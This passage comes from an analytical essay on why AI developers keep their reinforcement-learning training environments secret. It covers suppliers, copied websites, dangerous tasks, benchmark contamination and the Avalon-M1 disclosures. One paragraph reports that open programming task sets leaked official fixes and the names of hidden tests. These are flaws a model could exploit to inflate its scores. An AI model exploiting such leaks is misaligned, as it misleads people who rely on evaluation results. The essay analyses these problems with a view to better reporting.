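Secrecy probably hampers forecasters more than well-connected competitors, because rivals may also know more about each other's environments than the public does. Suppliers sell non-exclusive environments to several developers, and EconoTimes reports that they may adapt or reuse environments for new buyers. Insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the backers of Bespoke Labs. Hackers breached Mercor in 2026, and ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes the American lead in specialised data as rapidly vanishing.

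The objection still partly applies to summary statistics. A rise from 5% to 12% in bug fixing would reveal a change in the developer's priorities. The measured effect of training on environments that resemble public tests is the figure forecasters most need, but it is also more sensitive, because a rival could use it to decide which environments to buy.

A developer could reduce this problem by waiting six months and then publishing a single estimate that covers all the environments resembling a benchmark. The delay would make the estimate much less useful to a rival planning its next training run, but would matter little to a forecaster correcting a trend over several years.

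### Supplier contracts

An exclusive contract probably limits what either side can reveal, and a supplier that hopes to resell its tasks would not want a customer to publish them. This is an inference, because the interview study covers the price of exclusivity but not the confidentiality terms. Some contracts may even prevent a developer from naming its supplier. A supplier would have a much weaker claim to a developer's count of its own training attempts than to the tasks, and a large buyer could ask for new contracts to permit publishing that count.

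Suppliers already publish similar statistics. According to EconoTimes, Mercor reported in September 2026 that its specialists had prepared 1,928 tasks to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor can use that 11-point gain to show customers that its tasks work.

### Copied websites and software

In the summer of 2025, lawyers at United Airlines noticed a nearly perfect copy of the company's website, including its name and logo. The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, explains that a startup called AGI built the copy to train agents. After United sent a takedown notice, AGI renamed the site "Fly Unified" and removed the logo. AGI has also imitated Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail.

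Robin Feldman, a law professor, said that training on such copies could violate copyright, but that courts might eventually permit it. The founder of another startup that builds copies also acknowledged the legal uncertainty. No leading developer gave legal risk as its reason for secrecy, but a company that buys these copies would have an obvious motive not to disclose it.

Developers often can't train on real sites instead of copies. Reinforcement learning may run thousands of agents at once, and many sites block that kind of traffic. Using agents on live sites also carries some legal risk. In Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, a federal court in California made a preliminary finding that an agent may break the law by continuing to access user accounts on a site that prohibits it, even when, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains, the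 user has given permission. The ruling, which faces an appeal, makes copies look more attractive, although it doesn't address training on them.

If a developer released its copy of a website, the original's owner could examine every button. Releasing a list of sources would be almost as risky, because an entry such as "replica of an airline's booking site, 2025" would show the owner where to look. But a statement that 3% of training attempts involved booking travel would give a lawyer very little to use in a lawsuit.

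Some environments avoid the copyright problem because the software's maker helps build them. Barber and Denain think this is likely in partnerships such as Anthropic's with Benchling, for biology software, and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe. Other environments may raise privacy concerns. The coding company Cursor, for example, can build training tasks from its users' data, and it could not safely release those tasks without checking what the users had put in them.

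### Dangerous tasks and free practice

An environment that teaches a model to break into computer systems could help anyone with an open-weight model train it to do the same. Environments for work with dangerous biological agents would raise similar concerns. ChinaTalk raised both concerns in a November investigation into sales to Chinese developers, according to EconoTimes, but did not establish that any reported sale involved such material. A developer could reasonably refuse to release these environments, but those risks would not justify withholding an imitation spreadsheet or the share of training attempts spent on cybersecurity.

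Harmless environments can also be worth copying. EconoTimes reports that SemiAnalysis believes Surge AI sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a major role in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that American policymakers should use existing law to stop such sales. If a developer published its environments, competitors, including Chinese ones, could use them without having to buy them.

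But secrecy about the supplier makes research results harder to interpret. A Surge AI team later trained GLM-4.6 in its simulated computer-parts retailer. If SemiAnalysis is right, the model may already have been trained in other Surge environments before that experiment, and even a list of suppliers would help readers interpret the result.

Publishing an environment that resembles a test would let other developers train their models for that test too. Its solutions could also end up in the web text that later models learn from, and any flaws in the environment would spread with it. *Avalon-M1* found that one open set of programming tasks exposed the official fixes through the projects' version histories, and that another returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Openness also helps people find and repair such flaws, which weakens the objection to publishing. The objection hardly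 applies to summary statistics, which nobody can train on.

### Embarrassment and missing records

A developer that reported a four-point drop without matched practice would give customers a reason to trust its headline score less. No developer appears to have admitted to keeping its environments secret for this reason, but the same motive may also have helped to stall the earlier protocol for reporting leaked questions.

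Buyers and sellers of training environments have very different incentives. Mercor, a seller, wants to show that its tasks raise scores, while a developer wants to show that its scores reflect general ability. The same 11-point gain could be good publicity for Mercor and awkward for the developer. Developers have more reason to object to a shorter disclosure, since a summary would make the gain easier to see. Their wish to avoid this attention explains the secrecy fairly well, but it is a poor reason for the public to accept that secrecy.

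Poor records are a more defensible excuse for secrecy. Suppliers often do not know how customers use their environments, and Barber and Denain note that this use probably changes as the customers' training methods change. Developers should know more than their suppliers, but their teams may have modified environments, merged them or reused successful attempts without keeping an easily searchable history.

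Publishing summary statistics requires better records than a full release does. A developer can release an environment if it still has the files, but to calculate exposure, the developer must know how often each model trained in that environment. Those logs may no longer exist for models that are several years old.

For new models, poor records are a much less convincing reason for secrecy. Training software has to choose a task for every attempt, so it can count the attempts. Every one to three days, the *Avalon-M1* team audited between 10,000 and 100,000 training sessions, extracting a record of each. It did so with several orders of magnitude less reinforcement-learning compute than leading developers use, and presumably with far fewer staff.

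### What Avalon-M1's list reveals

General Reasoning, the company behind *Avalon-M1*, has voluntarily disclosed detailed figures about its training environments. Its November 2026 report gives the totals used, 147 environments and 30,509 tasks, and the number of environments in each of eight sectors, including 48 in software, 22 in science and education, and 21 in financial services.

Readers cannot judge from those counts alone how closely the environments resemble the 18 benchmarks on which the team reports results. The 21 financial environments might include a close imitation of FrontierFinance, which is one of those benchmarks, or they might include nothing like it. The task counts could also mislead, because science and education has 85% of the available tasks but only 15% of the environments, and the training software chose an environment before it chose a task.

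Names are more useful. Elsewhere in the report, the team names ten open collections and 21 of its own environments, which makes some comparisons possible:

- **KellyBench**, a test of betting over a sports season, has a direct counterpart in training. The team discloses that it trained on a separate version with earlier seasons and odds. Working alone, the trained model lost 4.4% of its starting money on the test, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has the same base model, lost 98.7%.
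- **SWE-Bench Pro** resembles several of the open collections, which contain software-engineering tasks. On the 51 hard tasks that the team used, the model solved 27.5%, compared with 11.8% for Nemotron 3 Super. That is 14 tasks against six.
- **ProgramBench** scores a program by the share of hidden tests it passes. Many of the team's own software environments also reward the share of tests passed. The model scored 30.6% on the benchmark, compared with 13.1% for Nemotron 3 Super.

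A reader who knows about the KellyBench training should not treat the 94-point gap as a difference in general ability. The other two cases are less clear. Software was the largest training sector, so the model may simply have become a better programmer, and the report does not describe the tasks Nemotron 3 Super was trained on. Anyone can download the open collections and compare them with SWE-Bench Pro, but General Reasoning has so far only announced plans to release its own environments.

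The report also lacks a table of training attempts for each environment. A reader can tell that the model practised betting, but not whether this took up 1% or 10% of its training. A table with 147 rows, giving each environment's name, closest benchmark, start date and number of attempts, would provide most of the missing information. Audit records suggest that the team could produce one.

### Developers with less to lose

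Other companies publish environments too. Prime Intellect's open hub becomes more useful as more people contribute to it, and some of its environments use a lightweight library that makes them easy for outsiders to run. The *Avalon-M1* team also trained on environments that Xiaomi released with its MiMo-V2.6 model. Xiaomi earns most of its money from phones and other devices, so it can probably afford to give some training material away.

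General Reasoning has its own reason to be open, since it runs OpenReward, the platform that served all 147 environments, and a good public collection could attract users. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling access to closed models, which customers compare partly by their benchmark scores. These two companies would therefore risk more by publishing the same information, even if preparing it took them no more work.

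The safety argument is also different for leading developers. General Reasoning acknowledges that openness makes it easier to build more capable groups of agents, but it judged the release worthwhile partly because its model is well behind the frontier. A leading developer cannot give that reason for releasing the environments behind its strongest model, but it could still publish how many of the training attempts resembled each test.
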